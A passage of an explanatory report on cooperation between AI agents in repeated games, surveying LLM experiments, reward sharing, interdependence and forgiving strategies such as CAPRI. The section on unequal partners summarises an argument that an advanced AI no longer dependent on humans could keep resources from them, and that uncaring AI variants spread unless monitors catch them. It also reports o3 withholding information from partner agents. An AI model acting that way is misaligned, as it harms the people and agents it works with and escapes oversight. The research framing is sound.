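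The two agents gave the future a weight of 0 at the start and reached 1 by round five through a series of concessions. In round nine one of them raised its quantity to 4.5, which implies a weight of 0.6, and in the last round the weight was 0. These figures fit a late collapse better than the steady decline, in proportion to the rounds remaining, that Yao and colleagues describe. The weight was still 1 halfway through, and a proportional decline would have brought it to 0.2 or less by round nine. A late collapse also resembles what people do in games with a fixed end. The evidence comes from one model, and some of the study's prompts coached the agents in how to cooperate.

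### Small models that reason about one round at a time

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests. In each prompt, the researchers stated the exact number of rounds and told the agent to maximise its total score.

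Each model played 30-round games against four scripted partners, two extortionate and two generous. The harsher extortionate partner opened by defecting, cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation, and never cooperated after the model had defected. The more generous partner opened by cooperating and always cooperated after the model did. It also cooperated 18% of the time after it had cooperated and the model had defected, and 36% of the time after both had defected.

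Jung and colleagues calculated two scores. The first is how much more often a model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The second is how much less often it cooperated after a partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation. The table's last column comes from a separate group experiment. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | More cooperation with generous partners | Fall after exploitation | Effect of reliable neighbours |
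|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 53 | 93 | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 33 | 47 | +12 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 2 | 9 | +1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 | −28 | −12 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | 7 | 14 | −9 |

Llama cooperated more after a partner exploited it, and more with extortionists than with generous partners, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance. They say the reasoning models have the opposite weakness and focus on the current round. In one trace, Qwen3 wrote p for the chance that its partner would cooperate, calculated that cooperating was worth 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected because 4p + 1 is always larger. This reasoning is correct for one round, but it treats p as fixed, when the partner's next move depends on what Qwen3 does now.

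A high score on these measures doesn't always mean good long-run play. Against the harsher extortionist, an agent that always cooperates averages about 1.9 a round, while one that always defects gets 1. Refusing to be exploited would make sense if the partner might change its strategy, but these partners followed fixed rules. With the more generous partner, short-sighted play clearly earns less, since constant defection gets about 2.2 a round and constant cooperation gets 3.

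The researchers then added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. Qwen3's first score rose from 53 points to 80. The gain came from steadier cooperation with generous partners, while cooperation with extortionists collapsed with or without the reminder. Llama's score barely moved, from −12 to −10. The original prompt already contained the number of rounds and the goal, so the reminder added no new information about the game. Qwen3 could evidently take later rounds into account but often failed to do so. Jung and colleagues tried the reminder on only these two models. A prompt is also a more fragile remedy than fine-tuning a model to look ahead, which the section on forgiveness covers.

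In the group experiment, five copies of one model played in pairs for ten rounds at a time, without knowing who their partners were. In some groups, two copies were instructed to cooperate by default, punish defection only briefly and not exploit the final rounds. The last column of the table shows how the uninstructed copies changed compared with a group without instructed copies. Qwen3 and DeepSeek cooperated more when their group included instructed copies. Llama and Gemma cooperated less, so "compliance" doesn't describe well how they treat cooperative partners. The reminder also increased cooperation and delayed the first defections in Qwen3 here, but changed little in Llama.

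A last experiment used single rounds and varied whether future opponents would see the agent's move. Cooperation was higher when they would, by 12 percentage points among the reasoning models and 4 among the instruction-tuned ones, so the reasoning models did take the future into account when the prompt mentioned a specific consequence.

The contrast between reasoning models and the others is weaker than it looks from the group averages. Olmo, a reasoning model, barely responded to its partner's behavior. The two reasoning models that did respond are both built on Qwen models, so the difference may come from the Qwen family as much as from reasoning.

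### Does more reasoning mean less cooperation?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same companies. The games included a prisoner's dilemma played once and a public goods game, in which four players each keep or contribute some points, and the contributions are doubled and divided equally. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

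| Models (without reasoning → with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation within a single model as well. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contributions in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. o1 also paid less often than GPT-4o to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly (in 59 trials, compared with 98).

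One explanation is that the reasoning models correctly worked out the best move for a single encounter. A player who contributes a point gets half a point back, so keeping the point earns more whatever the others do, and there is no later round in which others could reward a contribution. If this explanation is right, a good reasoner should defect in a single encounter and cooperate when there is a future. GPT-5 did this at high reasoning effort in tests by Pal and colleagues, cooperating in 0 of 50 moves in the single encounter and 50 of 50 when there was a future.

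The other explanation is that reasoning models neglect later rounds even when the game has them. Li and Shirado's ten-round public goods game seems to support this. Groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

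However, the prompt did not say that the game would repeat. Li and Shirado wrote only that future interactions were uncertain, partly to stop the models from drawing on published advice about repeated games. The o1 groups' 20% matches the model's behaviour in a single round, as one would expect from an agent with no reason to plan for another. The model did contribute more when grouped with GPT-4o, so it responded to earlier rounds. The experiment can't show whether it would have neglected later rounds if it had known about them.

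Only models that were told there would be more rounds can provide evidence that agents neglect later rounds. Of these, Qwen3-8B still based its decision on a single round, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did not. So the single-encounter explanation probably accounts for most of Li and Shirado's result, and neglect of later rounds is a weakness of some small reasoning models. Neither finding implies that reasoning itself makes agents short-sighted. A cleaner experiment would switch reasoning on and off in one model and state continuation probabilities above and below the threshold. Good reasoning should increase cooperation when the probability is above the threshold and reduce it when the probability is below, whereas neglect of later rounds would reduce it in both cases.

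### Can simple games measure an agent's patience?

Cecilia Elena Tilli doubts that more prisoner's dilemma experiments would help much. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she argues that the games are too simple to generalise from and already appear in models' training data. Small changes of wording can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. Current agents may also cooperate because they are poor strategists, in which case their cooperation may not carry over to more capable agents. And a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently outside the test.

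The experiments above support her point about wording. In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt stressed that there would be no further interaction, it cooperated in none of 50. Pal and colleagues also added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt for their standard repeated game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then all stopped opening with cooperation, even though the prompt had already said that the reward was the total number of points. Raising the chance of the game ending from 1% to 50% had not stopped Claude or GPT-4o from opening with cooperation.

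Tilli proposes measuring individual properties of agents, each across many tasks, and studying how each property affects what happens when agents interact. Her list includes altruism, trustworthiness, how easily others can exploit an agent, and the discount factor. Measuring one property at a time makes it easier to separate patience from general reasoning ability. The tasks don't need to resemble famous games.

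The threshold formula suggests one way to estimate an agent's discount factor. Suppose a mill's agent knows that the bakery plays grim trigger, so distrust doesn't affect its choice. It should ship good flour when the stated chance of another order, multiplied by its discount factor, is at least 0.5. If it switches from cheating to honesty when the stated chance reaches 80%, its discount factor is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. This method can't estimate a discount factor for an agent that never switches, such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose opening move never changed. And if the estimate changes whenever the product is software or office supplies instead of flour, the agent has no stable discount factor.

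If Tilli is right, the cooperation rates in this section are poor predictors of how agents will trade. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, because the wording and the familiarity of the game are the same in both conditions. Changing only the stated chance of ending moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 77% cooperation to 2%, so that model can use such information. Some failures are also more informative because the game is familiar. GPT-4o-mini cooperated even when the game was almost certain to end, although defecting is the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma in that case.

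Tilli still thinks simulated games are useful for testing specific predictions. For example, an agent with a measured discount factor of 0.63 is predicted to cheat under a supply contract with a 70% chance of renewal and to deal honestly under one with a 90% chance. Researchers could test this by running both contracts in realistic ordering software.

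## Making partners depend on one another

Two parties are interdependent when each one's results depend on the other's actions or continued success. If a mill's agent gives little weight to later weeks, the threat of losing future trade with a bakery won't stop it from cheating. But whoever designs the trade can tie the mill's results to the bakery's, so that the mill loses something this week if it cheats.

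Whether a party has a reason to help its partner depends on whether it needs the partner's next action or the partner's continued success. A bakery that cannot bake on Tuesday unless the mill delivers on Monday depends on the mill's next action. This gives the mill bargaining power but gives neither side a reason to be generous. If the bakery would also lose money if the mill went bankrupt, it has a stake in the mill's continued success and gains by helping the mill, even if the mill never finds out.

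### A stake in the partner's success

In Gilbert Roberts's stake model, such help is worthwhile when sb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the partner, and s is the helper's stake, the amount the helper gains for each unit the partner gains (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021, *Cooperating to show that you care*). Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain help between relatives, has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of s.

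Suppose each agent in the flour trade adds a share s of its partner's profit to its own.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 3s | 0 + 5s |
| **Agent defects** | 5 + 0s | 1 + 1s |

Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so it is the better move when 3s > 2. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so it is better when 4s > 1. Once s exceeds 2/3, cooperation is the better move whatever the partner does. The continuation probability does not affect this result, so even an agent with no patience would cooperate in a week it knew was the last.

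A smaller stake changes the agents' incentives but doesn't ensure cooperation. At s = 0.5, each agent does best by cheating if its partner is honest and dealing honestly if its partner cheats. A large stake is also dangerous if only one side has it. If the buyer has a stake of 0.7 and the supplier has none, the supplier will ship the cheap blend every week, and the buyer will keep paying in full while making no profit of its own.

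Successful cooperation can itself give partners a stake in each other. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, considers a partner that is about to become unavailable, perhaps through injury or bankruptcy. At δ = 0.9, an honest mill is worth 3 a week for ten weeks on average, so a bakery with no other source of flour should pay up to 30 to save it. If the bakery has an 80% chance of finding an equally good mill, it should pay at most 6. Easy replacement therefore reduces the help partners give each other when nobody is watching, but in Barclay's model it usually increases the help that others can see, because an observer might be the next partner.

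### Sharing rewards

A designer who controls the agents' rewards can directly set each agent's stake in the others' rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) analyses agreements in which each agent keeps a fixed proportion of its reward and gives the rest to the others. It calculates the largest proportion agents can keep while cooperation remains the dominant choice.

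If two agents in the flour trade each keep a proportion k of their own profit and give the rest to their partner, each receives 3 when both cooperate. An agent that defects on a cooperator receives 5k, so cooperating is better when k is below 3/5 (or below 4/5 if the partner defects). At k = 3/5, an agent keeps 60% of its own profit and receives 40% of its partner's, so it weights its partner's profit at 40/60 of its own, the same 2/3 as before.

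With more agents, how much each must share depends on who receives it. In one of the paper's examples, three players stand in a ring, and each can give up 1 so that the next player gains 3. If each splits what it shares equally between the other two, each must give away 40% of its reward to make cooperation dominant. If each shares only with the player whose help it needs, 25% is enough.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested reward sharing with groups of seven reinforcement-learning agents in two simulated worlds. In one, apples grew back more slowly the more the agents picked. In the other, apples grew only if agents spent time cleaning a river. The researchers first trained the agents without sharing, then reduced the proportion of their own rewards they kept, step by step. In the first world, the total harvest averaged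 295 apples when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. In the second, the harvest was highest when they kept 25%. One agent there cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received only its share of the other agents' rewards.

Dividing all rewards equally, which would leave each agent with 14% of its own, did no better. Willis and colleagues suggest that full sharing makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and can produce "lazy" agents that let others do the work. In a third world, sharing slightly reduced the total reward. Further tests showed that this world was not a social dilemma, so there was no conflict for sharing to resolve.

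### Real and apparent teamwork

Designers also create dependence by giving agents complementary skills or information, or by arranging a task so that one agent's output is the next agent's input. This does not guarantee that the agents will use each other's work. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether they do.

The test describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before an agent can take it, and its effects, the facts that it makes true. Two actions by different agents are interdependent if the earlier action's effects are among the later one's preconditions. For example, one cook puts an onion on a counter, and another cook picks it up. The interdependence is constructive if it also meets two further conditions:

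- The onion ends up in the finished soup.
- The cooks are not passing it in a loop. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver had not already held it in that state.

Biswas and colleagues applied the test to the cooking game Overcooked, using four types of agent trained to work with unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen, the two cooks had to work together to make soup, while in the other, either could make it alone. When agents in the second kitchen played with copies of themselves, the types called COLE and HSP both scored 120 despite a large difference in teamwork. COLE pairs averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies, and HSP pairs averaged only 1.8.

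The agents also played with people. In the kitchen where teamwork was optional, they failed to take up 70% to 98% of the interactions that people started, compared with 37% to 41% in the kitchen where it was necessary. The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.19 where teamwork was optional and 0.81 where it was necessary. The second correlation is high partly because every soup in that kitchen needs a handover.

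A team can sometimes work well with little interdependence. Two cooks who work separately may serve just as many soups, and neither has to stop when the other does. The test also doesn't show that the help was necessary, because a cook who takes an onion from the counter might easily have fetched one. To find out how much a team depends on one agent, a designer can remove that agent and measure the fall in output. When Biswas and colleagues rewarded constructive interdependence directly in preliminary training runs, the agents worked together more, but their scores stayed about the same.

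### When helping is free

If an agent loses nothing by helping, Roberts's condition holds for any stake above zero. Yadav and colleagues tested this case in the information-sharing experiment described in the first section. They told the agents to maximise the group's revenue, which amounted to giving each agent a stake of 1 in every partner, yet o3 still withheld information. Telling an agent to value its partners' success evidently doesn't guarantee that it will help them.

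The two models not covered earlier fell somewhat short both in sharing information and in doing their own tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% of the scripted policy's total unaided, 91% when the system made requests automatically and 80% when it answered them automatically. DeepSeek-R1 reached 46%, 71% and 76% in the same three conditions. Across all eight models, general ability correlated only weakly with performance (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

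Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. They spelled out the three-step policy ("Protocol" in the table), paid a small bonus for sharing, and limited visibility. Limited visibility hid the other agents' revenue and the public system messages, and removed each agent's record of its own private notes. The table shows how much each remedy changed the number of completed tasks.

| Model | Unaided, % of script | Protocol | Bonus | Limited visibility |
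|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

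The bonus makes sharing profitable even for an agent with no stake in its partners, which fits the bonus's large effect on o3. But o3 still completed only about half as many tasks as the script. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output under limited visibility, from 12 tasks to 25, but the script completed 204.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing other agents' revenue made some models competitive. That may be right, but limited visibility changed three things at once, and a shorter prompt alone might help a weak model. Claude's 15% fall over five runs is too uncertain to show that strong cooperators need to see the group's progress.

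Longer games did not reliably help. Extending the game from 10 rounds to 30 raised o3 from 15% of the script's total to 25%, but lowered GPT-5-mini from 66% to 39%. Adding partners could make results worse. With 20 agents instead of 10, Claude fell from 65% to 51% and DeepSeek-R1 from over 40% to 20%.

### What dependence costs

Suppose the bakery wants a special flour that nobody else buys, and the mill would have to spend 20 on equipment to make it. The flour would bring in 36, so the two businesses would gain 16 between them. But once the mill has bought the equipment, the bakery can renegotiate the price. If they then split the 36 equally, the mill gets 18 and loses 2 overall. A mill that foresees this won't buy the equipment, so both businesses miss out on a worthwhile deal.

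What economists call the hold-up problem arises whenever one party makes an investment that has little value outside the relationship. An AI agent might make such an investment by adapting its software and data formats to one partner. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) models bargainers who can build a reputation for refusing to change their offers. In this model, parties invest too little if and only if the social benefit of investing is large enough. Hold-up may therefore prevent the most valuable investments.

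If the bakery paid half the cost of the equipment in advance, each side would make a profit of 8. A contract that fixes payments can also help, but not if the buyer can get around it. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) examines an option contract that the parties can renegotiate, using a one-shot hold-up game between language-model agents. The buyer can still set the price after the seller has invested, so standard models predict no more investment than without a contract.

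Dependence also lets one agent's failure stop another's work. If eight agents each perform one step of a task, and each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, the task succeeds only 66% of the time. A second flour supplier would protect the bakery against a failure at the mill, but would also make the mill easier to replace, which would reduce the bakery's stake in keeping the mill open.

### Unequal partners

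Mutual dependence can disappear if one side becomes much more capable. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that mutual need alone will not keep humans and advanced AI on good terms, although some people hope it will. Mutualism here means that each side is better off than it would be without the other. Bargaining may not achieve this, because it guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which could be less than it had before the two sides met.

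In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human labour and infrastructure. Human cooperation is then worth at most 1 − θ of that output, so an AI that doesn't care about humans will give them at most 1 − θ of the resources. Suppose AI has made resources four times as productive when humans use them. Humans then need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, and trade can provide that share only while θ is below 0.75. The AI's capability does not appear in this condition, because greater capability raises output with and without human help in the same proportion.

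Humans also have leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI when talks fail. Mohseni assumes that as the AI grows more capable, it depends less on humans, and any loss they can inflict shrinks relative to its output. Once both kinds of leverage are gone, humans stay better off than before AI only if the AI cares about them.

That care may not last if AI variants that keep more resources spread faster. In the model, uncaring variants take over unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that caring variants give up. If caring variants give humans 25% of their resources and uncaring variants lose half of theirs when caught, monitors must catch at least half of the uncaring variants.

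One objection is that very unequal partners stay together in nature, as cells do with their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that such relationships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Most of the horse and mule population in the United States disappeared when tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals. Another objection is that an independent AI might leave humans alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then be no worse off than before AI, although the mutualism would still have ended. The argument's weakest point is that Mohseni assumes capability brings independence instead of deriving it from the model.

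The argument about leverage also applies to two AI agents. Suppose the bakery's agent becomes so good at finding other flour that a breakdown would leave it with 2.5 a week instead of 1. Its grim-trigger threshold rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8, while the mill's stays at 0.5. If a breakdown would leave it with 3, the threat of a breakdown cannot deter it from cheating, and the mill would have to offer better terms. Mohseni also shows that when several identical suppliers can provide what the stronger party needs, each supplier gets only what it would have without a deal. This could affect AI agents more than people, since copies of one model can easily replace each other unless their principals own something scarce.

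But a more capable agent is not necessarily more independent. The bakery's agent might out-negotiate the mill's every time, and the bakery would still need the mill's flour. In Anthropic's office market, the stronger model got better prices, which is evidence of bargaining power but not of independence. The mill's owner can also switch to a stronger model, a remedy that humans facing advanced AI don't have.

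Unequal capability alone also doesn't leave the mill worse off than if it had never met the bakery. For that to happen, the mill must lose something it already had because cooperation broke down, and it usually loses little if it can return to its other customers. It has much more to lose if it has just spent 20 on equipment for one buyer. The weaker agent is therefore most exposed after making an investment that only the stronger one can use.

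## Forgiving mistakes without inviting exploitation

Partners that depend on each other lose more when cooperation breaks down, and it can break down by accident. Suppose both agents in the flour trade play tit for tat, and the only mistake either makes is in week 2, when the bakery's agent misreads an invoice and makes a false deduction.

| Week | Bakery | Mill | Profits (bakery, mill) |
|---|---|---|---|
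| 1 | Pays in full | Full grade | 3, 3 |
| 2 | False deduction, by mistake | Full grade | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Pays in full | Cheap blend | 0, 5 |
| 4 | False deduction | Full grade | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Pays in full | Cheap blend | 0, 5 |

In week 3 the mill retaliates for the deduction, while the bakery cooperates because it received good flour the week before. From then on they take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 a week instead of 3.

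Only another error can end the alternation. If the agent that was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the agent that was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect every week until another error restarts the alternation. If errors are rare, the pair eventually spends half its weeks alternating, a quarter with both cooperating and a quarter with both defecting. Each agent then averages 2.5/2 + 3/4 + 1/4 = 2.25, which is (T + R + P + S)/4.

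Two agents that chose by tossing coins would earn the same average in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that this average is the same for any error rate between zero and one-half. A lower rate only delays the decline. If each agent errs 1% of the time, the pair has an 82% chance of getting through ten weeks without an error, so the problem is most serious in long relationships.

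The bakery's mistake was an error of execution, since its agent meant to do one thing and did another. An error of perception would occur if the mill's agent misread an honest payment as a deduction. Tit for tat starts the same cycle of retaliation after either kind of error, but some of its replacements correct only errors of execution.

### Forgiving some defections

Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, so an isolated error, whether of execution or perception, doesn't trigger retaliation. But a mill that knows the bakery follows this rule can cheat every other week and average 4, while the bakery averages 1.5.

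Generous tit for tat is harder to exploit because its forgiveness is random. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it cooperates with probability g after its partner defects. The encyclopedia credits Molander (1985) with calculating the most generous safe value:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first term deters occasional cheating. A mill that cheats once and then returns to honesty gains T − R = 2. With probability 1 − g, the bakery retaliates and the mill gets 0 instead of 3 the following week. Cheating doesn't pay if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. The second term deters constant cheating, which brings the mill 5g + (1 − g) a week. That is no more than 3 if g is at most 1/2. The lower limit applies, so the bakery should forgive a third of defections. (The encyclopedia gives 25% for these payoffs, but its own formula gives 1/3.)

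Molander's formula assumes that next week's profit counts as much as this week's. If the relationship continues each week with probability δ, the first condition becomes 3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2, so forgiveness is safest in relationships that are likely to last. At δ = 0.9, the bakery can safely forgive at most 26% of defections, and at δ = 2/3 it can't safely forgive any.

When two generous players play each other, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. The strategy doesn't need to know what caused the defection, so it corrects both types of error. An agent that always defects averages 2.33 against it, less than it would earn by cooperating, but the generous player averages only 0.67.

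More errors do not always justify more forgiveness. In a tournament that altered 10% of moves at random, tit for tat came sixth of 21 strategies. Tit for two tats beat it, as did two programs that estimated how much their partner's moves depended on their own. As the error rate approaches one-half, a partner's moves become random, so the best reply is to defect.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. After its accidental deduction, the bakery has earned 5 and repeats the deduction, while the mill has earned 0 and switches to the cheap blend. Both then earn 1, both switch, and cooperation returns two weeks after the error. The same sequence corrects an error of perception.

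According to *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012), the strategy is subgame perfect only if 2R > T + P. An agent that deliberately cheats earns T and then P before cooperation resumes, instead of R twice. In the flour trade both sides of the condition equal 6, so the condition narrowly fails, and an agent that values next week's payoff less than this week's gains by cheating. At δ = 0.9, cheating brings 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 over the two weeks, while honesty brings 3 + 2.7 = 5.7. If mutual cooperation paid 3.5 instead of 3, honesty would pay at least as much as cheating whenever δ was 0.6 or more.

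An agent that always cheats does even more damage, because win-stay, lose-shift keeps switching back to cooperation. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011) notes that the strategy "collects the sucker's payoff (S) on alternate rounds". In the flour trade, the cheat averages 3 and its victim 0.5.

Evolutionary theorists nevertheless value the strategy's tendency to exploit unconditional cooperators, even though it is unattractive. If the strategy defects by accident against an agent that always cooperates, it earns 5 and keeps defecting, whereas tit for tat would go back to cooperating. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* explains that unconditional cooperators can therefore spread unnoticed among tit-for-tat players, which makes the population easy for defectors to exploit.

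The order of moves also matters. If the bakery could inspect the flour before paying, the agents would move in turn instead of together. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable when players move together, errors are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large. When players alternate, every stable cooperative strategy with a one-round memory has to forgive mutual defection at random. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) simulated a wider set of simple strategies in the alternating game with noise. The cooperative equilibrium they found was a mixture of strategies dominated by Forgiver, which retaliates once and then tries to restore cooperation.

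### Accepting a deserved punishment

The tit-for-tat cycle continues because the bakery retaliates against a punishment it deserved. Under contrite tit for tat, an agent that knows it defected by mistake accepts one defection in return and continues to cooperate, so the trade recovers after a single punishment. The economist Robert Sugden studied players of this kind, which the encyclopedia describes as able to see their own errors and "atone" for them.

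The strategy still punishes unprovoked defections, so a cheat gains no more from it than from tit for tat. However, it is vulnerable to errors of perception. If the mill misreads an honest payment as a deduction, it ships the cheap blend and considers this justified. The bakery knows it paid in full, so it retaliates, and the mill takes the retaliation for a new offence. The agents then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would.

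Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looked for strategies that are both forgiving and impossible to exploit in the long run. They distinguish partners, which share the payoff from mutual cooperation but make sure that exploiting them doesn't pay, from rivals, which never let the other player earn more on average than they do. A friendly rival is both. The difficulty is that it must forgive mistakes and punish malice without knowing which one it faces. (The next section covers ways to identify intent.)

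Murase and Baek checked every deterministic strategy with a memory of up to three rounds. No strategy with a one-round memory qualifies. Eight of the 65,536 with a two-round memory do, as do about one in 2.6 million of those with a three-round memory. They named one of the last group CAPRI after its five rules:

- Cooperate while both sides are cooperating.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
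- Punish a partner's defection by defecting once.
- Recover cooperation if either side cooperates during mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

If the bakery accidentally makes the deduction, the mill ships one load of cheap flour, the bakery pays for it in full, and both cooperate the week after. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes an earlier friendly rival with a two-round memory. That strategy takes a week longer to restore cooperation and goes through a round of mutual defection.

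CAPRI needs the third round of memory to tell an offender from a punisher. Suppose the bakery cheats on purpose, accepts its punishment, and cheats again as soon as the mill returns to good flour. In the last two weeks of the record, the mill defected and then the bakery did, just as if the mill had committed the first offence and the bakery were punishing it. A mill that remembered only those two weeks would accept the new deduction as deserved, and the bakery could repeat the trick indefinitely. A mill that also remembered the week before would know that the bakery cheated first.

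Murase and Baek assume that errors are rare and occur in execution, and that later payoffs count as much as earlier ones. Following their table of moves after an error of perception gives a poor result. If the mill misreads one honest payment, the two agents' records differ, each eventually treats the other as a cheat, and by the fourth week after the error both are defecting. They continue until one cooperates by accident.

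The next table compares the strategies when each one trades flour with a copy of itself. Costs are the pair's combined undiscounted loss, in thousands of dollars. The last column gives the average weekly profit of a partner that always cheats.

| Strategy | Cost of one accidental defection | Cost of one misread payment | Constant cheat earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 a week until another error | 1 a week until another error | 1 |
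| Tit for two tats | 1 | 0 | 1 (4 if it cheats every other week) |
| Generous tit for tat (g = 1/3) | 3 on average | 2 on average | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 1 a week until another error | 1 |
| CAPRI | 2 | Rises to 4 a week until someone cooperates by accident | 1 |

If both agents can consult the same delivery log, contrite tit for tat and CAPRI best combine quick recovery from mistakes with protection against exploitation. Generous tit for tat is safer when the agents may disagree about what happened, although it loses something to cheats. An apology can sometimes settle a disagreement sooner, as the section on repair describes.

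### Extortion

An extortionate strategy exploits a partner's willingness to settle for less than a fair share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example called EXTORT-2. With the flour payoffs, it cooperates with probability 7/8 after mutual cooperation, 7/16 after its partner has exploited it, 3/8 after it has exploited its partner, and never after mutual defection. These probabilities guarantee that its average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is twice its partner's.

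A partner that always cooperates averages 2.25 and the extortionist averages 3.5. The partner could defect every week instead, but then both would earn 1. An agent that adjusts its play to earn as much as possible will therefore give in. Tit for tat and CAPRI never let a partner stay ahead in the long run, so they hold an extortionist to 1, but they also earn 1.25 a week less than they would by always cooperating. That loss may still be worthwhile if future partners are watching.

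Two extortionists that meet also earn only 1 each, because neither can gain twice as much as the other. This helps explain why, in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, extortionists do very well in single contests but badly in large, evolving populations. Generous strategies, which cooperate and forgive defection, replace them.

### Language models against classic strategies

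In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 classic strategies. Matches used the flour payoffs and either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as the best classic strategies. They opened by cooperating, retaliated when partners defected, and forgave some defections. Their advantage grew more slowly against strategies that adapt to their opponents, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the models' play had exploitable patterns.

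The models did less well when a cooperative partner suddenly began to defect every round. Their cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again, even though the partner was still defecting and had given them no reason to forgive it.

The overall result warrants caution. The paper's main text doesn't name the models, and it contradicts itself on whether they adapted faster than the ten people tested. The paper also measures success partly by wins over individual opponents. Tit for tat can never outscore a partner in a match, so a high number of wins may reflect exploitation more than good cooperation. The tournament also did not add accidental errors, which are the main difficulty for forgiving strategies.

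Results also depend on which strategies take part. Tit for tat won Axelrod's two tournaments in the early 1980s but placed fourteenth of 50 in a close replication about twenty years later. According to the encyclopedia, public collections of strategies may also be unrepresentative, because people tend to add strategies that beat those already there.

### The Memory Curse

All the strategies above use a short record or a simple count, but a language-model agent can read a complete transcript of past dealings. In *The Memory Curse* (May 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether a longer transcript helps. They ran seven open models on four games, with two or three copies of the same model playing together for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many of the most recent rounds each prompt showed, from 0 to 80. Every prompt also gave a 99% chance of another round and told the agents to maximise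 their long-run total. The agents reasoned in writing before each move.

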